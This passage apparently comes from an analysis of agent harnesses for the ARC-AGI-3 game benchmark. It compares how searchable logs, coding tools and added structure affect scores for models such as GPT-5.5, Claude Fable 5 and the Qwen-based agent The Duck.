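The evidence is clearer when a model can run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, the searchable-log harness by Fox and colleagues, which has a prompt of only about 30 lines. In TU93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote programs for combat and for the patrols, along with a script that compared its predictions with its observations. This is full analysis by synthesis, which the harness hadn't prescribed.

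Earlier models did this too. In S5I5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator, replayed the logged actions through it and used the mismatches to correct a rule. In M0R0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator and searched the possible positions of both blocks, finding routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% for the same agent without the log.

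GPT-5.5 therefore didn't need instructions to build and use a simulator, but it did benefit from having a record to test it against. Fox and colleagues measured what the log and the tools contribute by giving GPT-5.5 the log with different sets of tools, and a limit of 500 actions per game:

| Tools available with the log | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
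| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% with the full set of tools but no log. The log was therefore of little use to a model that could only read it, and the coding tools helped much more when the model had a complete record to analyse.

The 24.0% is still far above the 0.43% from the official test, although that test used different games. Under the official conditions, GPT-5.5 mistook CD82 for a game about falling sand. As a coding agent, it did well on CD82 even without the log, so the earlier failure didn't come from a fixed limit on what it could work out.

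Fox and colleagues also deleted the agent's own files after every call to the model. This lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with it. An agent that loses its notes and scripts can apparently rebuild what it needs if it still has the evidence. However, the agent also kept some of its earlier thinking, because the log included a summary of its plan for each action and the recent conversation remained available.

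The log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. In G50T, for example, the player creates ghosts that repeat the player's earlier paths, so planning depends on what happened many moves earlier. A complete log also helped in NetHack, a long dungeon game whose rules a model probably knows already. Over five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. That gain more likely came from remembering past mistakes than from discovering rules.

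### How much structure to add

A harness that prescribes checks may hinder a model that can devise its own. The strongest support for this view comes from Tufa Labs, whose agent, The Duck, won a prize in June for the best open-source entry so far in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. According to ARC Prize's announcement, The Duck uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model that writes and runs Python in a live session. The model can view the screen as an image, as a grid of characters or in separate segments. Tufa Labs reports that its hand-designed tools made the agent worse, and that the improvements came from images and better base models.

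The result from the third-placed agent, forge, supports the same conclusion. Its builder had added one component to propose several actions and another to choose between them, but forge's best run had all the extra components switched off.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%. This is good evidence that a small team's offline system can handle many unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence against added structure, because the final entry may have differed from The Duck, and a competition score doesn't show what any one tool contributed. The tools that Tufa Labs removed may also have been poor ones. Forge's builder also found that tests on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores, which makes it hard for any entrant to tell which changes helped.

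Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track, and their results support using a little structure. PRO-LONG records everything in a log and leaves the analysis to the model. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by between 15.7 and 21.0 points. In a comparison limited to 500 actions per game and counting the better of two attempts, PRO-LONG with Fable 5 scored 82.1%. Schema scored 84.4%, but it used about four times as many tokens and a second model. When Fox and colleagues raised the limit to 2,000 actions, Fable 5 scored 94.6% without taking the better of two attempts.

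Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has a similar design, with a growing log, text search and the ability to run scripts. Its developers report 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. So for strong models, a complete record and a few general tools can replace nearly all of the specialised routine.

The Duck and PRO-LONG differ more in memory than in tools. The Duck keeps only its recent messages, continually removing the oldest. Fox and colleagues found that a complete log did much better than one with only the last 25 actions. But their models were larger and ran without the competition's limits on hardware and time. Under those limits, a long history may take too much computation to process.

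Frieder's competition agent takes a middle approach by keeping files of notes on the rules. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, close to Tufa Labs' winning score, though the two scores may not cover the same games. Running The Duck with a complete searchable log on the competition's hardware would show whether a small model gains enough from its full history to make the log worthwhile.
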